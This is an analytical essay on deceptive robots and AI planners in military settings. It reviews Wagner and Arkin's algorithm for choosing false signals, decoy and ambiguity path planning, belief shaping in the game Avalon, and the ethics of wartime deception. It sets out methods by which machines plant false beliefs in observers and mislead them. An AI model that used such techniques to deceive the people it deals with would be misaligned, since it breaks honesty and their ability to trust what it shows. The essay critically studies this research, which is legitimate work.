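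Their running example is a valuable robot on a military base that the enemy is about to overrun. The robot can hide in one of three corridors, and an enemy soldier will search one of them. The robot needs to decide whether the situation calls for deception, what false belief would help, and which signal would produce it.

For the first decision, the robot represents the situation as an outcome matrix. This is a table that gives each party's gain or loss for every combination of actions. The robot computes two numbers from it. Interdependence, α, measures how far one party's outcome depends on what the other does. Correspondence, β, measures how far the parties' interests agree, from −1 for pure conflict to 1 for fully shared interests. The situation warrants deception if

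α > *k*₁ and β < *k*₂,

where the designer sets the two thresholds. If the enemy's choice makes no difference to the robot, it has nothing to gain from a false signal. If their interests agree, a true signal would serve it as well. Wagner and Arkin tried the test on five standard situations from game theory, with thresholds of 0.49 and −0.33.

| Situation | α | β | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
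| Competition | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends |

In the game of Chicken, each party can play safe or take a risk, and both do worst if both take the risk. Wagner and Arkin say that whether deception is warranted in Chicken depends on the size of the reward for the risky action. But they print the same numbers for Chicken as for Trust, and with those numbers the test would rule out deception in both games.

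They also ran the test on 1,000 random matrices, and 19.1 percent passed. A simulated robot that deceived in those cases did significantly better than one that never deceived, even when one deception in five failed. But the experimenters had programmed the other party to act on the false information. The result is evidence of how much a robot would gain from a successful deception, but not of whether it could carry one out.

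Next, the robot chooses the false belief. Suppose there are only two corridors and the robot hides in the left one. The searcher gains 10 by going left and loses 10 by going right. The algorithm subtracts 20 from the searcher's payoff for going left and adds 20 to the payoff for going right, which gives −10 and 10. The robot tries to make the searcher act on this altered table, which Wagner and Arkin call the induced matrix.

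To find a signal that will have this effect, the robot needs a model of the searcher. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts cause which evidence. The robot's location *X* causes its heat *H*, its sound *S* and its tracks *T*. For each false signal it could leave, the robot computes P(*X* | *H*, *S*, *T*), the probability that the searcher will assign to each corridor. In the paper's example, if heat, sound and tracks all point right, the searcher assigns 93.1 percent to the right-hand corridor and 3.45 percent to each of the others. The robot multiplies the searcher's payoffs by these probabilities and picks the signal whose result is closest to the induced matrix. It leaves that signal before the searcher chooses, and hides somewhere else.

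### Hide-and-seek

Wagner and Arkin tested the method in a simulated game of hide-and-seek with three corridors. The hider could leave false heat, sound or tracks. There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including no sensors. Before the game, the hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered truthfully.

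The hider escaped 78 percent of the time when it asked nothing and 95 percent when it asked all three questions. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a seeker that guesses will miss about 67 percent of the time. They are also close to what we would expect if seekers believed every signal they could sense and otherwise guessed. A hider that picks one kind of signal blindly would then reach half of the seekers and escape in ½ + ½ × ⅔, or 83 percent, of games. A hider that knows the sensors could reach every type of seeker except the one with no sensors, and would escape in ⅞ + ⅛ × ⅔, or 96 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a deceiver benefits from sending signals the enemy can receive, but it doesn't show how well this works against an enemy who receives them and is suspicious.

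The experiment with physical robots used two small wheeled machines with webcams. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot on its way to hide usually knocked some of them over. Each robot first made ten trips to each place to learn which fallen markers went with which destination. The hiding robot then drove as if towards one place, knocked over the matching markers, and went to another.

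The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. That is weak evidence, because a seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would do at least that badly in about three of every ten sets of 20 trials. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the right pattern of markers are stronger evidence. The seeker went to the wrong place in all of them, which guessing would produce in about one of every 200 sets of 13 trials. The hider produced the wrong pattern in the other seven trials and escaped in two of them by luck. The five failures all came from errors in producing the signal. In two, the robot missed the markers altogether, and in three it knocked over one that gave away its real position.

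Wagner and Arkin deliberately left a control condition out of the simulated game because beating a weak opponent would prove little. Neither robot could learn from earlier games, so the seeker could not detect that the markers were misleading.

### Patrols and shills

Arkin's laboratory later borrowed deceptive strategies from animals. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin modelled a robot that guards several stores of supplies. When alone, the robot visits each store with a probability proportional to the number of items there and stays one second per item. A raider can easily read this patrol by noticing where the robot lingers. Some tree squirrels visit empty sites when a rival is near, and the robot did the same when it detected a raider.

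In 30 simulated runs of each kind, the raider took 10.4 minutes on average to start stealing from a robot that used the trick and 7.69 minutes from one that didn't. Tests with real robots showed the same pattern, though there were only five runs per patrol type at each time limit. Given three minutes, the raider found a store in all five runs against the honest patrol and in two of five against the deceptive one. Given five minutes, it found one in every run against both. So the deception gained a little time, which could matter if help is on the way. The raider was an easy opponent, because it went back to wandering after finding an empty site.

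Arkin's 2012 overview, *Robots that Need to Mislead*, adds a case about bluffing. Some birds drive off predators by mobbing them, and a weak bird can join the mob and pretend to be strong. In simulations, bluffing worked best when the bluffers brought the mob up to the size that made the predator flee. In smaller mobs, fewer birds died if all of them were honest, because the predator attacked and punished the bluffers. A small force that uses decoys to look larger may face the same problem if it still doesn't look large enough to deter the enemy.

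Later work moved from single robots to teams. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan simulated a leader that tried to draw up to twelve robots to a spot 200 metres away. Some runs added shills, which are confederates that mix with the targets and encourage them to go along. The targets followed once they saw enough other robots moving fast. When seeing one or two was enough, the leader usually succeeded alone and shills made no significant difference. In a harder version, some targets had to see as many as seven. On open ground, the leader then drew away a median of 0 percent of the targets without shills, 42 percent with one shill and 100 percent with two, in ten runs of each.

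A large obstacle brought the median back to zero, however many shills took part. The shills lost sight of their leader and stalled behind the obstacle with everyone else. The deception depended on the leader's movements being legible to the shills.

In 2012 Arkin described the field as in its infancy, especially for deceptions that must last beyond a single encounter. Several researchers have since worked on that problem. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) models deception as a multi-stage game in which robots revise their beliefs about each other. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) chooses paths for a simulated robot that must repeatedly mislead the same people. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) cites Wagner and Arkin and considers observers who watch only some of the time.

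Other research aims to help the seeker. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) again uses hide-and-seek as the test, in realistic simulation and with real robots. The seeker knows which strategies the hider might follow and has to infer the actual one from partial views. Arkin's 2022 abstract, *Misdirection and Counter-deception in Robot Teams*, describes a project that studies how teams can resist misdirection as well as produce it.

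### The cost of deceiving

The oldest objection to deception is that it uses forces that could be fighting. Clausewitz considered deception a last resort, and commanders have often hesitated to divert effort to a plan that does harm if the enemy sees through it. The 2nd Cavalry Regiment could use the vehicle that carries its decoy emitter to evacuate wounded soldiers instead.

The US Army's tactics manual says that deception takes time and material and carries risk, but is "almost always worth the costs". Little systematic research supports this claim. Ryan and Singer quote a 2003 RAND report that found the scientific literature on deception among animals richer and more rigorous than the literature on military deception. A better argument is that uncrewed machines reduce the risk to soldiers, since nobody has to sit in the decoy. The figures from Ukraine suggest that this is sometimes enough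 to make deception worthwhile, but that the outcome depends heavily on what the enemy fires in response.

Machines that choose their own deceptions could also contradict one another. US doctrine requires central planning so that every unit tells the same story. If twenty vehicles each picked the false signal that best suited their own position, the enemy might receive twenty conflicting stories. But the doctrine allows decentralised execution, so a commander could set the false story and let the machines choose which signals to send and when. This would keep most of the advantage of autonomy.

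### An enemy who compares sensors

A false signal may also fail because the enemy checks it against another source. According to a CIA maxim named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, deception gets harder as the victim gets more channels of information, but within limits, the victim is more likely to believe a deception that arrives through several channels the deceiver controls.

Wagner and Arkin's example can show how much this matters. Three signals that all pointed right made the right-hand corridor 27 times as likely as either of the others. If the signals carry equal weight, each multiplies the odds by 3. Suppose the robot fakes sound and tracks on the right but can't suppress its own heat on the left. The odds for right, left and centre are then 9 to 3 to 1, and the searcher gives the right-hand corridor a probability of 69 percent instead of 93. If the robot fakes only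 the tracks, while its heat and sound both give it away, the searcher gives 69 percent to the corridor where the robot is hiding.

In the simulated game, by contrast, seekers with more sensors were generally easier to fool. They apparently had no true signals to compare with the false ones. A real headquarters produces heat, traffic and supplies as well as radio signals, so a radio emitter alone is unlikely to fool an enemy with a thermal camera for long.

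Maurin expects adversaries to retrain their classifiers on decoys they have confirmed, and thinks a new false signature will probably work only briefly. That may be long enough, because a deception has to hold only until the enemy has committed its forces. Even a decoy that the enemy rejects may take up an analyst's attention. But a force that relies on decoys will have to keep changing them.

### Autonomous weapons as victims

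Some critics argue that autonomous weapons are themselves so easy to deceive that states should ban them. In the late 2010s, researchers made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle, and put stickers on a stop sign that made another classifier read it as a speed limit sign. False GPS signals can send a vehicle to the wrong place. A human operator might notice the error, but a weapon that operates without supervision may attack before anyone notices.

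The critics worry most about civilians. If an army knows that a weapon detects tanks by their heat, it may disguise its tanks as buses. The other side may then set its weapons to attack anything that resembles a bus, which would kill bus passengers even though each side had responded sensibly to the other.

This is a serious objection to weapons that select targets unsupervised in places where civilians live, but it applies much less to an unarmed decoy. People can be fooled too, as the soldiers at Kotlyne demonstrated, and experiments with stickers don't establish how often the same tricks would work in combat. The vulnerability is also another reason for an army to make its own machines readable, because an operator who can see what a weapon has taken for a tank has at least some chance of stopping it.

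### Misreading in a crisis

Deception that helps during a war can be dangerous just before one. If an army near a tense border broadcasts the signals of a brigade that doesn't exist, the other side may conclude that an invasion is coming and strike first. Unintended false signals can also create this risk. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles after detecting sunlight on clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

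*Military Deception* predicts "a more jittery world" if AI makes deception dominant, because states that know they can't tell what an opponent is hiding are likely to feel insecure. The essay offers no evidence from an actual crisis. Uncertainty could also make an attacker more cautious, and US joint doctrine lists deterring hostile actions as one purpose of deception. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the false signal suggests that a force is hard to destroy or that it is about to attack.

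Wagner and Arkin's test isn't much help here. It gives no clear answer for games of Chicken, and theorists often model a crisis as Chicken because each side wants the other to back down and both want to avoid a war. The test also covers only one encounter between two parties, so it leaves out the harm a state suffers if its false signals lead an opponent to disbelieve a true one later.

Rivals have sometimes agreed to make their military behavior legible to each other. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would signal their intentions when close to each other and would not simulate attacks. States could extend the idea by marking autonomous craft to show whether a crew is aboard, or by announcing how those craft will react when approached. Such measures would be compatible with wartime deception if they applied only until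 fighting began. But a commander would want decoys in place before then, while the opponent is still deciding whether to fight.

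## Planning one behaviour for friendly and hostile observers

Wagner and Arkin's robot had to deceive an enemy but had no friendly observers to inform. Both friends and enemies watch the machines at the obstacle, and when jamming cuts the radio, they may have only the machines' movements to judge by. A planner then has to find behaviour that reveals a machine's goal to friends while hiding it from enemies.

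In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) turned this into a formal planning problem. They write that earlier researchers had assumed the observers were all friends or all enemies. Their example is a footballer whose feint confuses an opponent while signalling to a teammate. Their funders included the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force.

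### The actor and its observers

The actor is the machine that plans. It has full information about its own situation and must reach a true goal, which is one of *n* candidate goals. Two observers, one friendly and one hostile, know the candidate goals and what the actor can do, but not which goal is the true one.

Each time the actor takes an action, each observer receives a signal rather than seeing the action directly. The observer's sensor model specifies which signal follows from each action and the state it leads to. Several actions can produce the same signal, and the observer can't tell those apart. In one of the test problems, a machine moves around a grid. The enemy learns only whether each move was vertical or horizontal. The friend learns only which pair of directions the move belongs to, north and east or south and west. If the machine moves north, the enemy knows that it went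 north or south, and the friend knows that it went north or east.

An observer's belief is the set of states of the world that it still considers possible. When a signal arrives, the observer takes every state in its old belief, works out where each available action would have led, and keeps only the results that would have produced the signal. If *o* is the signal at step *t*, the new belief is

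*B*ₜ = { *s′* : some action *a* leads from some *s* in *B*ₜ₋₁ to *s′*, and the sensor model gives *o* for (*a*, *s′*) }.

The true state always remains possible, because it produced the signal. So if the friendly observer is left with only one possible goal, that goal is the true one.

Kulkarni and colleagues judge a plan by what each observer believes at the end. Let *x* be the number of candidate goals that the enemy still thinks possible and *c* the number that the friend still thinks possible. The goal difference is

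(*x* − *c*) / (*n* − 1).

The score reaches 1 when the enemy has ruled out no goals and the friend has ruled out all but the true one. It is 0 when both have the same number of goals left, and negative when the enemy has fewer left than the friend.

### Two packages from one factory

In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. A1 and A2 are at factory A, and B1 and B2 are at factory B. There are six possible pairs, four of which mix the factories. The friend has a barcode database that identifies a package's factory but not the individual package. The enemy can't tell any of the packages apart.

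If the truck loads both packages from factory A, only one pair fits what the friend sees. Six pairs still fit what the enemy sees, so the goal difference is (6 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 1. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the four mixed pairs fit what the friend sees. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report a score for this plan, but their formula gives (6 − 4) / (6 − 1), or 0.4.

The perfect score overstates the planner's achievement, because the two plans deliver different packages. If the customer needs A1 and B1, the friend will be left with four possible pairs whatever order the truck loads them in. The truck did well because it happened to have a goal that the friend could recognise. A planner looks for the best way to reach a given goal, and it can't make a goal easier to signal than the available actions allow.

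An enemy could exploit this. Suppose he knows that the truck favours pairs from the same factory, because its friends can read those. When he sees it load two packages, he discards the mixed pairs and is left with two. The goal difference falls from 1 to 0.2, and his chance of guessing right rises from one in six to one in two. (This calculation isn't in the paper either, since its enemy knows nothing about the truck's habits.)

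The truck could remove the habit by delivering all six pairs equally often, which would return the enemy's chance of guessing right to one in six. But two trips in three would then involve a mixed pair, and the friend would guess right only half the time (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ¼). So the truck's signals to its friend worked partly because of a pattern that the enemy could also learn.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

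A planner can also require in advance that the enemy be left with at least *k* possible goals and the friend with at most *j*. Any plan that meets these limits guarantees that the enemy infers the true goal with probability at most 1/*k*, and the friend with probability at least 1/*j*. With *k* = 4 and *j* = 1, for example, the enemy would be right at most a quarter of the time and the friend would always be right.

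The guarantee assumes that all the candidate goals are equally probable, and this assumption fails when the enemy knows the truck's habits. If the truck takes a same-factory pair on nine trips in ten, the enemy still can't rule out any of the six pairs, but he gives A1 with A2 a probability of 45 percent, which exceeds the guaranteed maximum of 17 percent.

A related weakness is that an observer counts a goal as possible if any plan for reaching it fits the signals, however strange the plan. An officer who watches a mine-clearing vehicle drive ten kilometres north can't strictly rule out a breach in the south, but he will think one in the north more likely. Kulkarni and colleagues say that software that ranks goals by efficiency would be inaccurate here, partly because their actor doesn't have to take the most efficient route. That is a fair point about an enemy who expects perfect efficiency,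 but it applies less to one who merely thinks detours are unusual.

Both observers are also assumed to be perfectly rational. This is a cautious assumption about the enemy, since a careless enemy will usually do worse. It is an optimistic one about the friend, since a tired sentry who misreads one signal may rule out the true goal.

The planner is assumed to know both sensor models and what each observer knew at the start. This assumption seems the hardest to meet in war, because an army can find out what its own sentries' equipment detects but has to estimate what the enemy's can. Later work often keeps some version of it. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend the planning of legible and predictable behaviour to an observer who sees only part of what a machine does, and allow the machine's goal to change. But their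 machine still knows what the observer has received, which they consider realistic particularly when the same action always produces the same signal.

### When both observers have the same sensors

If the enemy gets hold of the barcode database, the truck cannot recover its advantage. As with the obstacle, observers with the same evidence and starting beliefs reach the same conclusions after every signal, so *x* equals *c* and the goal difference is 0 for every plan. Kulkarni and colleagues cover this case in a footnote, but it shows that planning can help only when the observers differ in their evidence or starting beliefs.

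A briefing beforehand can still give the friendly observer an advantage. The paper covers this by counting prior communication and background knowledge among the differences between two observers' "sensors".

The same reasoning gives a stronger result, which the paper doesn't state. Suppose the enemy can distinguish everything the friend can, and more. Then the friend still considers possible every state that the enemy does, so the enemy can never have more goals left than the friend, and the goal difference can't rise above 0. An allied sentry with binoculars may well be in this position if the enemy has a drone with a thermal camera overhead.

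One remedy is to give allies a code that the enemy lacks. Kulkarni and colleagues mention semaphore actions, which the actor and its allies agree on beforehand and which mean little to anyone else. A vehicle might stop twice on its way to the obstacle if the breach is real and once if it is not. Only allies who have the code can interpret the stops, so an army would first have to decide what each ally may know.

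### Trials on six kinds of problem

Kulkarni and colleagues tried two methods. The first is exact and represents the problem with many yes-or-no variables, covering each action, state and observer's belief at every step. A solver then finds the plan with the greatest goal difference for a set number of steps. The second method searches for any plan that meets chosen values of *k* and *j*. It tracks small parts of each observer's belief first, and larger parts only if necessary.

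Both methods involve a very hard computation. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, had already studied the problem with one observer at a time. In their example, a robot that assembles either chairs or tables can make its goal clear by picking up a seat before any legs. They proved that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. The general problem is at least as hard with a second observer.

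The trials covered six domains, or kinds of problem, with 30 randomly generated problems in each. Three were small, such as moving around an 8-by-8 grid, and their problems had three candidate goals each. The exact method achieved the highest goal differences there, but the search was faster and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored the observers did worst.

Of the other three domains, one involved stacking blocks and two involved delivering goods, with five candidate goals per problem. The exact method did not run on any of these. The search reached its 20-minute limit on 7 of the 90 problems. Its average goal differences were 0.26 for block stacking and 0.24 and 0.36 for the two delivery domains.

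With five candidate goals, each extra goal in the enemy's belief adds 0.25 to the score, so in the first two domains the enemy ended with about one more possible goal than the friend. The researchers required at least three goals for the enemy and at most three for the friend, so the guarantee holds even if each can guess right one time in three. The results also varied a lot between problems, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.26.

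These gains are modest, given that the researchers wrote the sensor models to give the friend more detail than the enemy in all three larger domains. The method still did better than planning for the friend alone or the enemy alone, which sometimes left the enemy better informed than the friend. No people took part as observers, so the trials show only what an ideal reasoner could infer, not what a soldier would infer.

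### Revealing the goal early

The goal difference measures only what observers believe at the end. The score is the same whether a friendly observer learns the truth at the last step or knows it from the start, but an allied company needs to know which breach is real before it moves.

The standard formula for a legible path gives more credit for early information. Yammanuru and colleagues take it from work that the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues published in 2013. For a path ξ that lasts from time 0 to time *T* and ends at the true goal *G*\*,

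legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*G*\* | ξ up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*,

with both integrals running from 0 to *T*. The score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on the earlier moments. The first half of the trip carries three-quarters of the weight.

Suppose a mine-clearing vehicle follows a road that forks towards the two breach points. Before the fork, an observer thinks each point is 50 percent likely to be the destination. After it, the observer is certain. The path scores 0.78 if the fork comes a quarter of the way along, 0.63 if it comes halfway, and about 0.51 if it comes nine-tenths of the way, which is barely higher than the score for a path that never reveals the destination.

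The formula also needs a rule for how the observer arrives at those probabilities. The usual rule assumes the observer expects efficient movement. For each goal, the observer adds the effort spent so far to the least effort needed to reach the goal from here, then subtracts the least effort the whole trip could have taken. The result is the detour, *D*, that the machine would be making if that were its goal. The probability of the goal is proportional to its prior probability times *e*⁻ᴰ. With equal priors, a goal that implies one more unit of detour than its rival gets about 37 percent of the rival's probability. A machine therefore makes its goal legible by moving in ways that would be wasteful if it had any other goal.

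Research on deceptive path planning uses similar reasoning to mislead a hostile observer. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) distinguish two common techniques in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*. In exaggeration, the machine heads for a decoy first, so that the observer thinks the decoy is very likely to be the real goal. In ambiguity, their term for obfuscation, the machine keeps all the goals as close to equally likely as possible, for as long as possible, in the observer's estimate. Both techniques depend on the observer expecting fairly direct routes and not suspecting a trick.

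### Observers with different views

Yammanuru and colleagues apply the legibility formula to friends and enemies who can each see only part of the ground. Every observer in their 2026 method has a known field of view and a motive between −1 for an enemy and 1 for a friend. For each observer, the planner scores only the stretch of path that the observer can see. It tries to raise a weighted sum of the friends' legibility scores and the enemies' illegibility scores, where illegibility is 1 minus legibility. It starts with a straight path, tries random variations, and shifts the path towards the better ones over 1,000 rounds. Against an enemy, the path can either head for a decoy goal while in view or stay out of view.

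The method worked well when the fields of view overlapped only in part. In one layout, a straight path scored 0.438 for legibility to both observers. The decoy strategy raised the friend's score to 0.539 and cut the enemy's to 0.294. Avoiding the enemy's view did even better. It scored 0.540 for the friend, because the machine could reveal its goal where only the friend was watching, and 0 for the enemy, who never saw the machine.

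The results were very different when one field of view lay entirely inside the other.

| Layout | Path | Friend's legibility | Enemy's legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's view inside the enemy's; friend weighted 1, enemy 0.25 | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Planned | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Enemy's view inside the friend's; friend weighted 0.25, enemy 1 | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Planned | 0.369 | 0.368 |

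In both layouts the two scores fell by nearly the same amount, so the planner misled the enemy only by misleading the friend as well. In the first layout it did this even though the friend counted four times as much. By the paper's stated objective, the straight path there is worth 0.57 and the planned one 0.54, so the planner would have done better to leave the path alone. (Yammanuru and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their software optimises a slightly different function, which rewards belief in the decoy goal, and that may be why it settled on a worse path.)

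Another of their tests shows that a planner can fail to make its path legible to a friendly observer even when no hostile observer is present. A path designed for an observer who saw everything scored 0.333 with an observer who saw only part of the ground, while a straight path scored 0.440. The designed path had curved out of the friendly observer's sight.

Each of these figures comes from a single layout that the researchers drew, with no obstacles and no human observers. The enemy in the model stays still, has a field of view that the planner knows, and shares no information with other observers, whereas a real enemy would probably send up a second drone.

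### An enemy who can block the route

The enemy at the obstacle watches the machine so that it can intervene, for example by moving reserves or laying mines across a road. Suttle and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, model an enemy that chooses from a list of such interventions. It picks the one it expects to hinder the machine most, given its belief about where the machine is going. The planner therefore tries to create a belief that leads the enemy to choose badly.

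This differs from hiding the goal as well as possible. For example, suppose a vehicle is heading south, and the enemy can block one of two roads. Blocking the northern road would delay a northbound vehicle by 10 minutes, blocking the southern road would delay a southbound one by 20, and blocking the wrong road would cause no delay. The enemy will block the northern road only if it thinks the probability that the vehicle is heading north is above two-thirds. Raising that probability from 10 to 60 percent doesn't help the vehicle, but raising it from 60 to 70 percent saves 20 minutes.

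Suttle and colleagues tested their planner on two grid maps where the enemy could put an obstacle at one of several points. They compared it with older deceptive planners, which assume that the enemy only watches, and with a conservative planner that prepares for the worst the enemy could do. The older planners sometimes made long detours to hide goals that the enemy couldn't interfere with.

The new planner had its clearest advantage when the enemy intervened during what the researchers call the critical deception window. This is the period when the enemy's belief is very sensitive to the machine's position, and the machine's costs are very sensitive to the enemy's actions. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on one map and steps 19 to 30 on the other. The new planner matched or beat the conservative one in these steps, though an older planner based on ambiguity overtook the new planner after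 step 26 on the second map. Outside the window the results were mixed, and the older planners did better on the first map.

This supports the view that a decoy has to work only until the enemy commits its forces. But the model assumes that the planner knows which interventions the enemy is considering and what each would cost, and that the enemy believes the vehicle's path shows where it is going. An enemy who suspected a feint might see the vehicle obviously heading north and block the south. The model also contains no friendly observers, so nothing stops the planner from sending a vehicle towards an allied position to draw the enemy there.

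### Shaping several beliefs in Avalon

Other researchers have let a machine learn from experience which beliefs to encourage. The main test in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* is five-player Avalon, a hidden-role game. Two players are spies who try to sabotage missions, and the other three are loyal.

For each observer, the learning player estimates the probability that the observer gives to each role it might have. After an action *a*, the new probability of role *z* is proportional to

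(old probability of *z*) × (probability that a player with role *z* would do *a*).

If a spy is twice as likely as a loyal player to approve a mission, approving it doubles an observer's odds that the player is a spy. The method applies this rule over *k* future moves and calculates how a small change in the player's behaviour would alter the observer's beliefs. A second network estimates how those beliefs affect the player's chance of winning. The training does not reward deception for its own sake, so the player may learn to reveal its role to an ally and hide it from an opponent.

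| Training method | Win rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| No belief shaping | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| Fixed reward for hiding the true role | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| One model for all observers, *k* = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| One model for all observers, *k* = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| A separate model of each observer, *k* = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 |
| A separate model of each observer, *k* = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 |

The best version clearly won more often than the player that did no shaping. Its win rate was 0.21 higher, a difference nearly four times its standard error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance. The contribution of modelling each observer separately is less certain. With *k* = 1, separate models raised the win rate by 0.19, but this is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

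The paper also concludes that hard-coded deception backfires, because a player who hides its role at every move behaves so cautiously that observers notice. This is plausible and would be a useful warning to armies, but the player with the fixed reward trailed the player without shaping by only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The method assumes that observers revise their beliefs roughly according to the rule above, and that the learning player can predict how someone in each role would behave. Errors in the player's model of an observer can add up with each move it looks ahead. In a second game, where players move around a large map and see only their surroundings, looking five moves ahead produced fewer wins than looking three ahead, although the results were very noisy.

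A more serious limitation is that the opponents learned alongside the player, so the player could adapt to their particular ways of reasoning. The paper leaves open whether the skill would carry over to opponents it had never met. A military system could train with its own side beforehand but would first meet its real enemy in the field, so the method may suit signalling to friends better than deceiving enemies.

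### An enemy who learns from each encounter

A deceptive route that works once may fail after many supply runs. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated vehicle across grid maps with five possible destinations. The enemy is a neural network first trained on trips without deception. On each new trip, it receives the first 40 to 60 percent of the path and assigns each destination a probability. After the trip, it receives the whole path and the true destination and updates itself. The vehicle's planner receives the probabilities the enemy assigned.

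A planner that changes its behaviour after each trip is always responding to an enemy that has since learned more. Cao and colleagues try to correct for this lag by adjusting the planner at two levels. After every trip, the planner changes its behaviour to lower the probability that the enemy gives to the true destination and to spread the enemy's belief more evenly. After every second trip, it also changes the starting point for those adjustments, looking for behaviour that will still deceive the enemy once the enemy has learned more.

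Each test lasted 400 trips, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. Planners with a fixed style of deception did well at first, when the enemy had seen only honest trips, and then got steadily worse. So did a planner that adjusted only after each trip. The two-level planner kept the enemy's estimated probability of the true destination lowest throughout, but its paths were slightly longer.

In a harder test, pirates chased the vehicle by heading for the destination the enemy thought most probable. As the enemy gained experience, the pirates caught the vehicle more often whichever planner it used, but the capture rate rose most slowly with the two-level planner.

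It is also unclear why the method works. According to the paper's theory, it works because of a mathematical term that accounts for how the enemy will learn, but the software uses a simpler approximation to reduce computing time. Some of the benefit may come from varying the paths more.

The enemy in this study has one advantage over a real enemy: it always finds out the truth. That is realistic at an obstacle, where the real breach eventually becomes obvious, but a real enemy may never learn where a supply truck was going. The planner also has an unrealistic advantage, because it receives the enemy's probabilities after each encounter. A real commander would have to infer them from the enemy's actions, which might also be deceptive.

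Cao and colleagues don't include a friendly observer. Their planner works by continually changing the vehicle's paths, so a friendly handler who had only its movements to go on would have to keep relearning its habits, just as the enemy does. The handler would have some advantage if the army shared the true destination of every past trip, including those the enemy never worked out. The size of that advantage is unknown, but an experiment like theirs could measure it by adding a friendly observer.

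## Which deceptions ethics and the law of war allow

The planners in these experiments were free to encourage any false belief that helped them, but an army is not. Few soldiers would object if a commander faked a breach in the north, but most would object if he faked a field hospital there. The enemy is equally wrong in both cases, so the size of his mistake can't explain the difference.

### Why soldiers may deceive an enemy

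Mattox (1998), then a US Army major, begins his thesis *The Ethics of Military Deception* by observing that Western philosophers have generally condemned lying, yet armies teach deception and admire people who are good at it. Immanuel Kant held that a lie always does harm, if not to a particular person then to humanity in general, because promises and contracts depend on people telling the truth. Augustine, often regarded as the father of Western just war theory, sorted lies into eight kinds and rejected all of them, including lies that protect an innocent person.

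Mattox finds it hard to imagine all states giving up deception, though an army that did so would avoid the puzzle. He thinks the other way out, saying that all is fair in war, is unacceptable for armed forces bound by treaties on humane conduct. His own argument has four steps.

1. A lie is wrong because it breaks good faith, which means that it betrays an expectation people share.
2. Both sides in a war expect the other to use decoys, feints and false messages.
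3. These deceptions therefore break no faith, and are not wrong in the way that lies are.
4. Both sides also expect certain signals to stay true between enemies, so faking those signals does break faith.

Mattox compares war to American football. A team that fools its opponents with a clever fake earns their praise, but one that threw the ball into the stands and back onto the field near the goal would earn only scorn. The rules can change, but players who break the rules they currently share act in bad faith.

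The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel described a case in which an English frigate reportedly made distress signals off the French coast and captured the sailors who came out to help. Vattel thought the trick deserved severe punishment because it would discourage people from helping ships in distress. He also argued that enemies owe each other good faith because, if neither side can believe the other's promises, they can't agree to stop fighting, and the war can end only when one side is destroyed.

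The second step of the argument is weak if it has to support the permission alone. People in a corrupt country may expect officials to take bribes, but that doesn't make bribery acceptable. Mattox sees this problem. He points out that Nazi Germany institutionalized genocide, and he treats good faith as an absolute moral principle that no convention can replace. But then he needs another reason to approve of deceptions that people expect, and he argues that they can shorten a war and reduce suffering. Much of the justification for deception therefore comes from its consequences, while shared expectations mostly limit which deceptions are allowed.

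Enemies may also disagree about the rules. Mattox imagines a football match between a soccer team and a rugby team, each playing correctly by its own rules and thinking the other's conduct strange. He thinks that an army may stop honouring white flags from an enemy who keeps abusing them, but that this doesn't release it from every other moral limit.

This difficulty is greater for machines because people have had little time to form expectations about them. Soldiers have long known what a white flag means, but they have no comparable understanding of an armed robot that stops moving. Until they do, Mattox's argument can't be used to decide whether faking a robot's breakdown is bad faith. His argument also covers only enemies, since allies have no reason to expect the same treatment.

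### Kant, consequences and robots

*Time* listed the hide-and-seek work among its top inventions of 2010, while a writer for *Wired* suggested that the researchers had made a "terrible mistake". Arkin responded with a short essay, *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, in which he calls for a debate without taking a side.

Arkin raises the possibility that if lying is fundamentally wrong, as the Kantian position holds, people have a right not to have robots lie to them. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, can justify some deceptions. A rescue robot might deceive someone to calm their panic, or a care robot might mislead a patient with dementia for the patient's own safety. Arkin suggests that even someone who starts from duties and rights could recognise the good intention in such cases, but he asks whether that justifies giving a robot the ability to deceive at all.

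He spends little time on military deception, the intended use of his research. He says it is widely accepted and quotes Sun Tzu and Machiavelli in support. The quotations show that people have long approved of it, but not that they were right to, so Mattox's thesis is more useful on this point.

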